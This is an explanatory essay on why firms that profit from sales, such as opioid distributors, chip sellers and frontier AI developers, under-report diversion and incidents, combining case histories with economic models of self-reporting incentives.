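# Self-reporting of diversion by firms that profit from the sales

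## What a seller is asked to report, and what it loses by reporting

Governments often rely on the companies that sell a dangerous or sensitive product to report when it reaches the wrong hands or hurts someone. In the United States, drug wholesalers must report suspicious orders from pharmacies, banks must report suspicious transactions, and drug makers must report injuries to patients. The government encourages exporters to disclose their own breaches of export rules, and a 2025 California law requires certain AI developers to report serious safety incidents. In each case, a truthful report could end business that the company makes money from.

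In 2007 the wholesaler McKesson supplied a pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people, with an average of 9,650 pills a day of the opioid painkiller hydrocodone. McKesson's threshold for reviewing such a customer was 8,000 pills a month. Federal rules required the company to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and take care not to fill them. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), McKesson staff flagged the pharmacy in May 2007 but neither visited it nor suspended deliveries until November, and the company shipped it about two million more doses in the meantime. Wholesalers had a financial reason to keep such an account, since another wholesaler, Miami-Luken, sold the Kermit pharmacy more than $3 million of drugs a year for six consecutive years, according to the West Virginia reporter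 Eric Eyre.

The reporting rule exists to catch diversion, the movement of a controlled good from its authorised buyer or use to a forbidden one. For medicines, *Drug Control* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, applies the word to legally produced drugs that people obtain illegally for non-medical use. A self-report is a firm's statement to an authority about a violation, a suspicious customer or an incident, whether or not a rule requires it.

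Diversion is also the central worry about AI accelerators, the chips (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known) that companies use to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls on commercial and dual-use goods, has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since October 2022. Chips can be diverted without being smuggled into China, or moved at all. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) counts a change of end user or end use within one country as a transfer, so a data-centre operator can divert chips that never leave the rack. BIS has since tightened the rules on remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement, in force since 19 November 2026,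 for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. House Democrats are seeking records on a Singapore investigation that involves Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Why regulators depend on sellers

The DEA did have its own information about places like Kermit. GAO found that about 1,250 manufacturers, distributors and disposal firms send more than 72 million transactions a year to the DEA's sales database. But most of those firms need to file only quarterly, after the drugs have shipped. A wholesaler sees an order before shipping it, so it can report a suspicious order while the shipment can still be stopped. When the drug company Southwood argued in 2007 that its entries in the sales database should count as suspicious order reports, the DEA rejected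 the argument for this reason and revoked the company's registration. The DEA was also slow to use its data. As late as 2020, GAO found no sign that the DEA ran recurring automated checks to flag suspect sales in real time or close to it.

A chip seller has a similar advantage over BIS, and probably a larger one. The BIS guidance says a careful seller should find out before a sale where the customer will install the chips, who will use them, where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and whether the data centre has the power, cooling and floor space to run them. It also lists warning signs, such as a large order bound for a home address, or a buyer that never bought advanced chips before the controls began. Several of these signs apply to buyers inside the United States, whose purchases need no export licence, so BIS may never see them. After the sale, the seller knows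 who paid, and a request for repairs or technical support can show where a chip has ended up.

An agency could collect some of this information by inspection or subpoena, but it would first need a reason to ask, which the seller's report is often supposed to provide.

### Three duties that are easy to confuse

"Self-reporting" can mean reporting a customer, confessing a violation, or admitting that a product has hurt someone. The incentives for each differ considerably, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

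The first kind of report is about a customer. A drug manufacturer or distributor must send the DEA a suspicious order report when an order is unusual in size, pattern or frequency. A bank must file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. The customer and the firm both gain from silence because both want the trade to continue. The firm has not committed the customer's offence, but it breaks the law itself if it fails to report.

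A wholesaler has more to lose by reporting than a bank does. A wholesaler that reports an order as suspicious is not supposed to fill it, so it loses the sale and possibly the whole account. The business may go to a competitor. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that when one wholesaler dropped a suspect pharmacy, others began supplying it. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) and shields the bank from liability for filing one. The rule does not require the bank to close the account.

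Export law handles customers in a third way. BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the export regulations, states that a person who learns of an export violation "may notify" BIS, and that this is not a reporting requirement. The same chapter forbids anyone to sell, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A chip seller that discovers diversion must therefore stop dealing in those chips, but it has no general duty to tell BIS why. One exception is that a firm that has made a statement to BIS, for instance about who will use the goods, must correct it on learning that the facts have changed. The November 2026 rule adds another exception. Morrison Foerster explain that it extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and lets sellers supply qualifying American-headquartered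 buyers there without a licence only if they report on the transactions. Those reports cover sales, so a seller can file them faithfully without suspecting anyone.

A firm that reports its own violation, by contrast, is liable by definition. A voluntary self-disclosure is a report that no rule requires, made in the hope of a lower penalty. NNSA's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Best Management Practices*, a guide from the US nuclear security agency, adds that the report must come before the government learns of the violation another way. The firm is the main party that gains from silence, and it may be the only one that knows about the violation. BIS treats disclosure as a mitigating factor and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating one. However, it promises no particular reduction in the penalty and can still refer the case to prosecutors. Disclosure therefore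 makes a penalty much more likely, but smaller than the one the firm would risk by staying silent.

When a firm's own product harms someone, there may have been no wrongdoing. An adverse event report tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a patient has suffered harm in connection with a drug or device. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires drug makers to report serious and unexpected events whether or not they think the drug was the cause, and allows them to deny that a report is an admission. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* also requires device makers to investigate each event and evaluate its cause. A maker has more to lose by reporting than a wholesaler does, because a bad safety record can reduce sales of the product to everyone, not just to one customer. It may also face lawsuits. But the patient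 and the doctor usually have no reason to keep quiet, whereas in diversion the buyer generally knows about the scheme and helps conceal it.

The triggers and deadlines of these regimes differ as well:

| Report | Who files, and with whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious order report | Drug manufacturers and distributors, with the DEA | An order of unusual size, pattern or frequency | On discovery |
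| SAR | Banks, with FinCEN | At least $5,000 that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect is linked to crime, or that has no apparent lawful purpose | 30 days after detection, or 60 if the bank has no suspect |
| Voluntary self-disclosure of a significant violation | Exporters, with BIS | The exporter's own violation | First notice as soon as possible; full account within 180 days |
| Adverse drug event report | Drug makers, with the FDA | A serious event that the drug's label does not list | 15 days |
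| Device report | Device makers, with the FDA | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs | 30 days |

One event can fall under more than one of these headings. Suppose a reseller in Singapore ships servers on to China. The reseller has committed a violation, and whether the manufacturer has too depends largely on what it knew when it sold the servers. If the manufacturer writes to BIS about the reseller, it hands over correspondence that BIS would use to judge the manufacturer. The manufacturer's lawyers will foresee this, and it is a reason to stay silent apart from the lost sale. Economists have formally modelled how a firm might weigh these disadvantages of reporting against the chance of discovery.

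### Four ways a report fails

The crudest reporting failure is an outright lie to the regulator. More often, the firm does not look for diversion, does not classify what it sees as reportable, reports late or vaguely, or buries the important report among trivial ones. The opioid wholesalers did all four.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that Miami-Luken had no programme for monitoring suspicious orders and left employees to judge which ones looked wrong. Not checking is especially attractive under a knowledge standard, where liability depends on what the firm knew or had reason to know, because a firm that never checks has less to confess. Rule-writers are aware of this, so banks must act on what they have "reason to suspect", and BIS warns exporters that they may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. Proving that a firm chose not to see something is harder.

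Classification is subtler because the firm has the facts but decides that they don't amount to a reportable event. Between May 2008 and July 2013, McKesson blocked more than 1,900 orders for hydrocodone and oxycodone from West Virginia pharmacies and reported none of them to the DEA as suspicious. It instead reported "suspicious customers", meaning customers it had already dropped. The law leaves firms a lot of discretion. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) confirms that each company decides whether to set order thresholds and at what level. The firm that loses money when an order counts as suspicious therefore has a large say in which orders count.

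An accurate report can be useless if it arrives late. Before 2008 McKesson sent the DEA monthly lists of large orders, and in December 2007 the DEA warned the industry that monthly reports on orders already filled did not satisfy the rule. Vague reports can be useless too, and the DEA has sometimes allowed them. Until October 2019 its electronic reporting system did not require a firm to explain why it found an order suspicious, according to GAO.

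A firm can also send more reports than an agency can handle, even without intending to. McKesson told the House committee that local DEA offices had asked it to stop sending its "excessive order" printouts because they were swamping the fax machines. If a firm fears punishment for a missing report but not for a pointless one, it will send many pointless reports along with the useful ones, and someone at the agency has to sort through them. Banking regulators recognise the problem. FinCEN (2025) and four other agencies issued answers to common questions about SARs so that banks could put their effort where it helps law enforcement most. The DEA also did not always make good use of the reports it received. Officials told GAO that field offices kept some suspicious order reports on paper in accordion folders, so investigators could not search them electronically.

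Outsiders can find it hard to tell any of these failures from a real improvement. AmerisourceBergen, another large wholesaler, reported 792 suspicious orders from West Virginia in 2013 and five in 2017. Its customers may have become more careful, or its system may have stopped catching much. The count alone doesn't show which, so evidence on whether reports are truthful has to come from somewhere other than the reports.

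### Where AI developers fit

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, gives some of these companies four main duties, listed in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Violations carry civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

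The comparison with wholesalers and chip sellers is loose here. When a model behaves dangerously in a test or gives a user harmful help, the incident is usually not diversion, because nothing has passed from an authorised buyer to a forbidden one. (Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would come closer.) A report of such an incident is most like an adverse event report, in which a company describes harm from its product and may have broken no rule.

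The commercial problem does carry over to AI developers. A developer that reports a serious incident may lose customers to a rival that has reported nothing, or have to delay a release. If it sells much the same model to everyone, it cannot contain the damage by dropping one customer, as McKesson eventually did with the pharmacy in Kermit. It may also have fewer outside witnesses than a drug maker. A patient or doctor can report an injury to the FDA even if the manufacturer would rather not, but when a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, the only people who know may work for that company.

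## When reporting pays: the calculation inside the firm

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, which set out the standard economic model of self-reporting, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) compared two penalties to explain what would make someone who has broken a rule report it when the authority might never find out. The model doesn't include lost sales. Adding a term for them extends it to a seller that would lose a customer as well as pay a fine, and changes the conclusions considerably.

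### Confession with no customer to lose

Each person in the model chooses whether to commit a harmful act that brings a private benefit. The authority examines people at random with probability p. Each examination costs money and, in the basic version, always reveals whether the person committed the act. An offender who is caught pays a penalty F. Everyone is risk-neutral, so a one-in-five chance of paying $10 million is as bad as paying $2 million for certain. An offender who stays silent therefore faces an expected penalty of p × F.

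Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders report themselves and pay a penalty r, after which the authority does not examine them. An offender reports if r is no more than pF, which is $2 million if F is $10 million and p is 0.2.

The authority does best to set r equal to pF. A firm deciding whether to offend then weighs the benefit against $2 million with or without self-reporting, so the same firms offend. But the offenders now identify themselves, which leaves fewer firms to examine. If 300 of 1,000 firms offend and each examination costs $50,000, examining a fifth of all the firms costs $10 million. When the 300 offenders report themselves, the authority examines a fifth of the remaining 700 for $7 million and deters just as many offences.

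The authority still has to inspect, since offenders report only because silence is risky. In the model's best scheme, the probability of inspection, p, is always above zero. The penalty, F, should be as high as the offender can pay, so that the authority can examine fewer people for the same effect.

A firm might also confess to a minor offence to draw attention away from a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version of their model with several offences of differing severity. The authority in that version examines people who report nothing most often, those who admit a minor offence less often, and those who admit the worst offence never. A seller that admitted to a few stray shipments would still face inspection, though less often than one that reported nothing.

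Arun Malik had independently published the same basic result about enforcement costs a year earlier, in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993). Malik studied pollution that depends partly on chance, which is closer to the position of a seller that screens its customers carefully and still has goods diverted. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds the benefit of early clean-up, since a firm that reports can start at once, rather than only if the authority catches it. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, credit Innes's later work with identifying a further saving, which is that firms that report spend less on avoiding detection. With diversion, there may be little to clean up after the goods have gone, but an early report can stop the next shipment.

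Even if an authority can make reporting attractive, many offenders keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for reporting may be too small, that offenders may misjudge the risk or not realise they have broken a rule, and that some know the authority is unlikely to catch them, but do not list lost sales as a reason.

### Adding the lost sales

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the offender decides whether to confess after the offence is over. The offender keeps the benefit either way, so the benefit does not affect the decision. But diversion is often a continuing trade, so a wholesaler that reports a pharmacy gives up future orders and must also answer for past ones.

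The calculation that follows is an illustration built on their model, and does not appear in their paper. Let S be the profit that the firm loses once the matter is known, whether through its own report or through the authority's work. Reporting costs the firm r + S for certain. Silence costs it F + S, but only with probability p. The firm therefore reports when

p(F + S) > r + S.

Suppose S is $100 million and the authority offers full amnesty, so r is zero. The firm then reports only if F exceeds $900 million when p is 0.1, or $100 million when p is 0.5. The table gives the threshold for other detection probabilities, and for a firm that must still pay $10 million after reporting.

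| Detection probability | F must exceed, with full amnesty | F must exceed, with a $10 million penalty after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.9 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 10% | $900 million | $1 billion |
| 30% | $233 million | $267 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $120 million |
| 90% | $11 million | $22 million |

Amnesty helps only a little here. When the detection probability is 10%, waiving the $10 million penalty lowers the threshold by a tenth, while raising the probability to 50% lowers it by almost nine tenths.

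Full amnesty may therefore not be enough, because it does not reduce S. If F is $500 million and p is 0.1, silence costs the firm $60 million on average, while reporting still costs it $100 million. The authority would have to pay the firm more than $40 million to make reporting worthwhile. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, advise against rewarding firms for reporting, partly because a firm could encourage misconduct, profit from it, and then collect the reward. The authority could instead reduce S by letting the firm continue to serve the customer, as banks may after filing a SAR, though this makes less sense when the product itself is the danger.

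The formula assumes that the firm loses the same S whether it reports or the authority finds out. In practice, detection takes time, and a firm that stays silent keeps earning until then. If it has collected half of S by the time the authority finds out, the threshold at p = 0.5 rises from $100 million to $150 million. But an authority that bars concealers from the entire market can make them lose far more than the one account.

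The value of p also changes. It jumps when an investigator calls or an employee resigns angrily, and a firm that was content to stay silent may then hurry to report. If the discount were still available at that point, firms would do best to wait for the investigator's call before reporting. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that when a scheme gives extra credit for an actual report, the firm should get it only if it reports before the government detects the offence, as with voluntary self-disclosure.

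### Why a firm might prefer not to look

The calculation so far applies to a firm that already knows about the diversion. Usually a firm must first decide how hard to look for it, and a rule that requires firms to report what they know can also make them prefer not to know.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed this problem for crimes by employees. American law generally holds a company liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even against instructions. This gives companies a reason to monitor their staff, since monitoring deters some offences and so lowers the company's expected penalties. But monitoring also produces evidence about the offences that still happen, and prosecutors can demand the company's records because a company has no right against self-incrimination. If a brokerage tapes its traders'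 calls to catch fraud, for example, prosecutors could use the tapes against it.

In Arlen and Kraakman's numerical example, five employees commit an offence if the company does not monitor them, and the government detects each with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half penalties plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring therefore costs the company money even though it reduces offences. Raising the penalty does not help, because the company would still expect to pay one and a half times as much in penalties if it monitored.

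Something similar can happen with customers. Suppose the law punishes a firm less for a diversion it did not know of, and call that lower penalty F0. Under a knowledge standard F0 may be small, or even zero if the firm also had no reason to know. A firm that would report whatever it found still prefers not to look when

p(F + S) > r + S > p(F0 + S).

Suppose S = 100, r = 10, p = 0.3, F = 400 and F0 = 50, all in millions of dollars. If the firm finds a diversion, concealing it costs 150 on average and reporting it costs 110, so the firm reports. If the firm never looks, the same diversion costs it only 45 on average, so it does best not to look. An authority that studied only the diversions this firm discovered would think it perfectly honest, because the firm reports the ones it finds.

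The firm doesn't need to suspect anything for this to hold. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a customer is diverting goods, it multiplies both 110 and 45 by one tenth, and not looking is still cheaper. The cost of an investigation only adds to the difference. (The example assumes that looking always finds the diversion, comes too late to deter it, and leaves p unchanged. A search that prevented diversion would be worth more to the firm, while one that left a trail of emails would be worth less.)

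A tougher penalty for concealment can make matters worse by giving firms more reason not to look for diversion. Suppose F were 100 instead of 400. A firm that found a diversion would hide it, at an expected cost of 60, which is only 15 more than the cost of ignorance. With F at 400, the firm would report the diversion instead, but finding it would cost the firm 65 more than ignorance. Even with full amnesty, reporting would cost 100, compared with 45 for ignorance, so the firm would still be better off not knowing.

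With the other numbers unchanged, the firm would prefer to look if p rose above about 0.73 or F0 rose above about $267 million. A knowledge standard that covers what a firm had "reason to know" makes looking more attractive, because it brings the penalty for missing obvious signs closer to the penalty for hiding them.

### Penalising the failure to look

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on what the firm did. The law would set a high default penalty for misconduct and reduce it for a firm that monitored properly, investigated its suspicions and reported what it found. A firm that monitored properly and found nothing would also get the reduction. If the law instead punished every diversion heavily, whether or not the firm could have known, a firm that searched honestly and missed a well-hidden scheme would pay as much as one that never searched. Arlen's problem would also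 return if the search itself made detection more likely.

In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, each offence does $10 million of harm, monitoring costs $5 million, and good monitoring gives a 50% chance of detection. They set the reduced penalty at the harm divided by that probability, or $20 million. A company that monitors then expects to pay $30 million in penalties for its three offences, plus $5 million for monitoring. A company that does not monitor expects to pay the default penalty once, so a default just above $35 million makes monitoring worthwhile. The default must also make it worthwhile to report an offence the company has found. If the government has an 80% chance of discovering the offence anyway, a default of $25 million would be enough for that, so one just above $35 million achieves both.

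The reduced penalty is deliberately set above zero, because a company that could escape all liability by running a good compliance programme would have too little reason to prevent offences in other ways or to give up a line of business that generates them. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, also argues against exempting companies for adopting a compliance programme that appears effective.

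Arlen and Kraakman do not include lost sales, which would require a higher default penalty for a seller. In the diversion example, F0 would have to exceed $267 million for a firm that did not look, while the penalty could stay at $50 million for one that looked properly and missed the scheme. The rarer diversion is, the higher F0 must be to make searching worthwhile. If looking costs $2 million, the $267 million threshold rises to about $333 million when one customer in ten is a diverter, and to about $933 million when only one in a hundred is.

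The scheme also makes a manufacturer's threats to report more credible. A manufacturer may warn resellers in their contracts that it will report any diversion, but a reseller who knows that the manufacturer would lose by reporting has little reason to believe the warning. Arlen and Kraakman make this point about employees, who will discount a company's threat to report them if doing so would only add to the company's own liability. A large enough default penalty gives the company a reason to carry out the threat after an offence.

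Its main difficulty is that a court has to decide whether the firm monitored properly. Arlen and Kraakman think this is fairly manageable, since the court need only ask whether some further measure would have been worth its cost. They are less confident about requiring a firm to perform every duty to earn any reduction, because a firm that expects to fail at one may give up on the others. They would often give separate credit for monitoring and for reporting. If courts cannot tell whether a firm found something and hid it, they see a case for reserving the full reduction for firms that actually report. A firm then cannot earn the full reduction by searching diligently and pretending to have found nothing, but it may spend too much on searching in order to find wrongdoing before the government does. When courts make mistakes, a very high default penalty also encourages firms to overspend on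 searching, and it could lead them to report too much.

American law already had rough versions of these ideas in the 1990s. The federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, allow fines of two to four times a base amount and reduce them for companies that have effective compliance programmes and report their offences. Arlen and Kraakman approve of the basic approach but think its structure gives too weak an incentive. They are more critical of the environmental audit privileges that at least 18 states had adopted by the end of 1996, which keep a company's internal audits out of court. A privilege makes it less risky for a company to look for violations but gives it no added reason to do so, and it can also protect the employees responsible for the pollution. Some of the best evidence on whether lower penalties lead firms to report comes from arms and export enforcement.

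### When a rival will take the order

A customer that one seller refuses can often try another, as the opioid wholesalers' customers did, so an industry can supply most would-be diverters even if each firm refuses nearly all of them. Suppose a would-be diverter can try five firms, and each independently refuses 90% of the time. At least one will supply the goods about 41% of the time. With ten such firms, the figure rises to about 65%.

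A firm that reports diversion loses the sale whether or not the diversion continues. If a rival makes the sale instead, it collects the profit and may win other business with it. This weakens the motives that the formula leaves out. An executive who would give up $100 million to stop a dangerous shipment may not give it up if a competitor will supply the goods anyway. Higher penalties help only if they also apply to a rival that doesn't report, and a foreign seller outside the authority's jurisdiction may face almost no risk.

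Reporting has one advantage over quietly refusing the sale here, because the authority can warn other sellers or go after the customer. If the authority does neither, reporting and refusing have the same effect on diversion. A rival may also raise p, because a firm that loses a customer to a less scrupulous competitor has good reason to tell the authority where the customer went.

The formal literature covers this only in part. Rablen and Samuel study self-reporting among a small number of competing firms and find that introducing it can raise or lower compliance, depending on how competitive the market is and whether enforcement costs grow with firm size. Compliance can fall because a regulator that saves money on enforcement may change its audit probability. But the firms in their model cause harm, such as pollution, through their own production, and the regulator sets fines so that firms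 always report it. The model therefore doesn't cover forbidden customers who move from a seller that reports to one that doesn't.

### Outside the formula

The formula treats the firm as a single profit-maximizing decision-maker, but the person who finds the diversion may be a sales manager whose bonus depends on the account. The manager receives the bonus this year, while the penalty may come in five years, after the manager has retired or changed jobs, and the shareholders pay it. Arlen and Kraakman note that companies cannot always tie pay to long-run profit, and Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, argues that civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on how managers behave. A penalty that makes reporting the better choice for the firm may therefore not make it the better choice for the employee who has to start the process. Some people also report because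 they think it is right, which the usual economic assumption of narrow self-interest leaves out.

Concern for reputation could favor either reporting or silence. News of a diversion may frighten off other customers and investors, which adds to S, but news of a cover-up may frighten off more of them, which adds to F. Arlen and Kraakman point out that market penalties work much like a fine that a company pays regardless of how carefully it monitored. On their own, they can therefore discourage monitoring, for the same reason that ordinary corporate liability does.

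Many of the penalties in the table are also larger than a small firm could pay. For a reseller that can pay at most $300 million, a $900 million penalty is no more of a deterrent than a $300 million one. With S at $100 million and full amnesty, such a firm reports only if the detection probability is above 25%, however far the penalty exceeds $300 million. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding by the economist Mark Cohen that 35.7% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. For firms like these, the authority has to rely on better detection.

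Finally, Kaplow and Shavell assume in their basic model that the authority does not investigate a confessed offender further. In practice, a report may lead an agency to ask about other customers, earlier years and the firm's whole compliance programme. If those inquiries cost another $20 million and the probability of detection is 10%, the penalty for concealment must exceed $1.1 billion, up from $900 million, before a firm with full amnesty will report. The inquiries would cost more for a firm with other violations to hide, so the firms with the most violations may be the most reluctant to report.

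## Whether the firm looks: opioid distributors and suspicious orders

A US drug distributor must by law look for diversion, so in principle it cannot save money by staying ignorant. But it designs the search itself, deciding how large an order must be for the software to stop it, how many people review the stopped orders, and how long they spend on each. Distributors that sold similar quantities of the same drugs have filed very different numbers of suspicious order reports, and much of the difference seems to come from these choices.

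### What the rule requires

The rule, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), is only three sentences long. A distributor must design and operate a system that brings suspicious orders to its attention, and it must inform the DEA of them when it discovers them. The third lists unusual size, pattern and frequency as signs of a suspicious order. The DEA set out a further duty, not to ship a suspicious order without checking it, in its 2007 decision against Southwood. Together, these duties work as follows:

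1. The system compares each order with the pharmacy's past orders, or with those of similar pharmacies, and holds it if it looks unusual.
2. The distributor reports the held order to the DEA or investigates it. If the investigation removes all suspicion, the distributor can ship the order without a report.
3. If any suspicion remains, the distributor must report the order, whether or not it ships the drugs.
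4. After reporting, it must either refuse the order or investigate and ship only if it finds that diversion is unlikely.

A distributor can therefore comply without investigating, by reporting every unusual order and refusing to fill it. It needs to investigate an order only if it wants to make the sale. Judge Pillard made this point for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017), the leading case on what the rule means.

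### Masters and the orders its software caught

Masters Pharmaceutical sold drugs wholesale to pharmacies nationwide. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling hydrocodone orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. The company settled in 2009 for $500,000 and built a new monitoring system. For each drug, the software set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total from the previous six months and held any order that pushed its 30-day total over that limit. It also held orders that came too often or at odd times. Staff were then supposed to call the pharmacy, check its explanation independently, and obtain a list of everything it had dispensed in the latest month.

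A limit based on a pharmacy's own history doesn't catch one that buys an enormous amount every month. But Masters got into trouble over orders that the software did hold. Hundreds of times, staff neither reported a held order nor investigated it properly. They deleted some held orders, and cut others down until they looked normal and then shipped them. A pharmacy called City View said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and Masters had no record that anyone asked for the homes' names. Some employees noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" and still did not report it.

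The legal dispute was about when a held order becomes suspicious. An administrative law judge thought an order became suspicious only once staff had concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and on that reading Masters had missed just one report. The head of the DEA disagreed, because suspecting diversion takes much less evidence than finding it likely. On the DEA's reading, Masters had to report every held order unless its staff had dispelled the suspicion. The DEA revoked the company's registration, which it needed to sell controlled drugs, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

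Pillard explained that cutting down an order defeats the purpose of the rule, even though the distributor ships fewer pills. A pharmacy's attempt to buy an unusual amount is strong evidence that it is operating illegally, and the DEA combines reports from different suppliers to find such pharmacies. If Masters trims the order without reporting it, the pharmacy can buy the rest elsewhere and the DEA doesn't learn about the original order.

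The ruling makes it riskier for a distributor to ignore a held order, which also gives it a reason to hold fewer orders. The court partly addressed this problem by treating size, pattern and frequency as only examples of what makes an order suspicious, so a distributor must also consider other signs, such as a pharmacy that takes cash for 85% of its controlled-drug prescriptions. But it is harder to prove that a firm should have noticed an order its software shipped automatically than to prove that an employee deleted one from the review queue.

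### How a distributor controls its own report count

In December 2022 the federal government sued AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), one of the three largest US distributors. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) accuses the company of changing its monitoring system in a way that sharply reduced the number of orders its staff reviewed. The details that follow are allegations, and the company disputes the government's account.

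The first control is the threshold, a limit on each pharmacy's orders. AmerisourceBergen's original software, introduced in 2007, grouped pharmacies by size and usually set each one's limit at about three times its group's average orders over 30 days. Compliance staff could raise the limit on request. According to the Department of Justice, the software held less than 1% of controlled-drug orders, but the company filed more than 35,000 suspicious order reports in each of 2013 and 2014.

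The second is the rule for combining thresholds. AmerisourceBergen began work on a replacement system in 2014. The new software compared an order with the pharmacy's own history, and the pharmacy's last 30 days of orders with those of its peers. A third threshold was up to ten times as high as the second. The software held an order only if it exceeded two of the three, so an order that was abnormal only for that pharmacy, or only compared with its peers, could ship automatically. A consultant had also considered a simple test for unusual frequency, such as holding orders from a pharmacy that placed two or three times its usual number in a month, but the company left it out. By 2017 the software was holding about 0.29% of orders, and the company filed fewer than 350 reports that year on orders placed with its main distribution business, about 99% fewer than in 2014.

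Staffing determines what happens to the orders that the software does hold. For much of the period the company had only five or six people assigned to review orders, all with other duties. One of them reviewed about 43,200 orders in 2014, often 240 in a day, while spending less than half of his time on it. In an eight-hour day that leaves under a minute per order, and he has admitted that he often cleared one in about 45 seconds. The compliance department's whole budget in 2014 was around $4 million, which the Department of Justice says was less than the company spent on taxis. Until late 2017, warehouse employees with little training could clear orders for drugs that the company classed as "low or medium risk", including fentanyl.

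Sales representatives generally visited new pharmacies and collected the questionnaires meant to reveal warning signs, even though they often earned bonuses for winning and keeping customers. An internal audit in 2016 found that questionnaires or related checks were missing for thousands of customers. A project to fill the gaps was less than 60% complete in January 2019. Company policy required reviewers to start with the questionnaire, which they could not do for many pharmacies.

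The Department of Justice illustrates the effect with a mail-order pharmacy in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Another distributor had begun rejecting the pharmacy's orders and, around 30 December 2015, expanded its investigation of the pharmacy. The next day the pharmacy completed an application to buy from an AmerisourceBergen subsidiary. The form showed that more than 60% of its purchases would be controlled drugs, and the compliance director's approval read "Approved. Thx." By the middle of 2016 the pharmacy was buying more than 400 bottles a month of levorphanol, a powerful opioid, although it had forecast about 75. It later bought the same types of opioid from two AmerisourceBergen subsidiaries, and each subsidiary checked the pharmacy's orders only against its own thresholds. Over several years AmerisourceBergen reported one group of four orders. The pharmacy pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring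 to sell opioids illegally.

AmerisourceBergen's policy was to reject any order it reported, but reviewers could also reject an order without reporting it, and the government alleges that they often did. These alleged violations are especially helpful for understanding the motive. The company had already given up the sale, so it cannot have failed to report the order to protect the profit on it. But a report could still lead the DEA to investigate the pharmacy and end the whole account. McKesson's blocked but unreported orders in West Virginia fit the same explanation.

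Such accounts could be profitable. The government says that AmerisourceBergen earned large margins on the controlled drugs it sold to a pharmacy in Gainesville, Florida, while losing money on everything else it sold there. Pharmacies also tend to buy nearly all their drugs from one distributor, so a distributor that refuses to supply opioids may lose the pharmacy's other orders too.

Cencora's *AmerisourceBergen Response to the Department of Justice Complaint* argues that the government chose the five most incriminating pharmacies out of thousands. The company says it reported more than 200 orders from one of them, nearly 100 from another and more than 50 from a third. It describes the Fort Lee pharmacy as an accredited specialist in cancer care, and says it closed the account and told the DEA. It also says the DEA did not follow up on the company's reports about two of the pharmacies, and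 left several registered to sell controlled drugs even after receiving reports about them. These points show that the system still produced some reports, but they don't explain why the total fell or why reviewers would reject an order as suspicious and not report it.

### Three reports in four years

Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor, filed three suspicious order reports between January 2014 and May 2018. DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) records the agency's allegation that the company shipped about 7,000 unusually large orders of oxycodone and almost 5,000 of hydrocodone from January 2014 to April 2018.

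The company told investigators that it had few reports to file because it screened new pharmacies and dropped bad ones. It also said that when it cleared a questionable order, "no record is maintained", so an outsider had almost no way to tell whether it had investigated the order carefully or not at all. From April 2017 its software looked for orders more than ten times the recent average for the same drug. The company also relied on the employees who filled the orders and on information from drivers and salesmen.

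The figure of 12,000 needs care because the DEA made a statistical mistake in its original charges. A common test counts a value as an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than three times the spread of the middle half of the data. The DEA had measured from the median instead, which made the cut-off too low and produced too many outliers. The company's expert found the error, and the DEA's statistician corrected it. Even so, Morris & Dickson admitted that its three reports were insufficient and that it had shipped orders without resolving warning signs.

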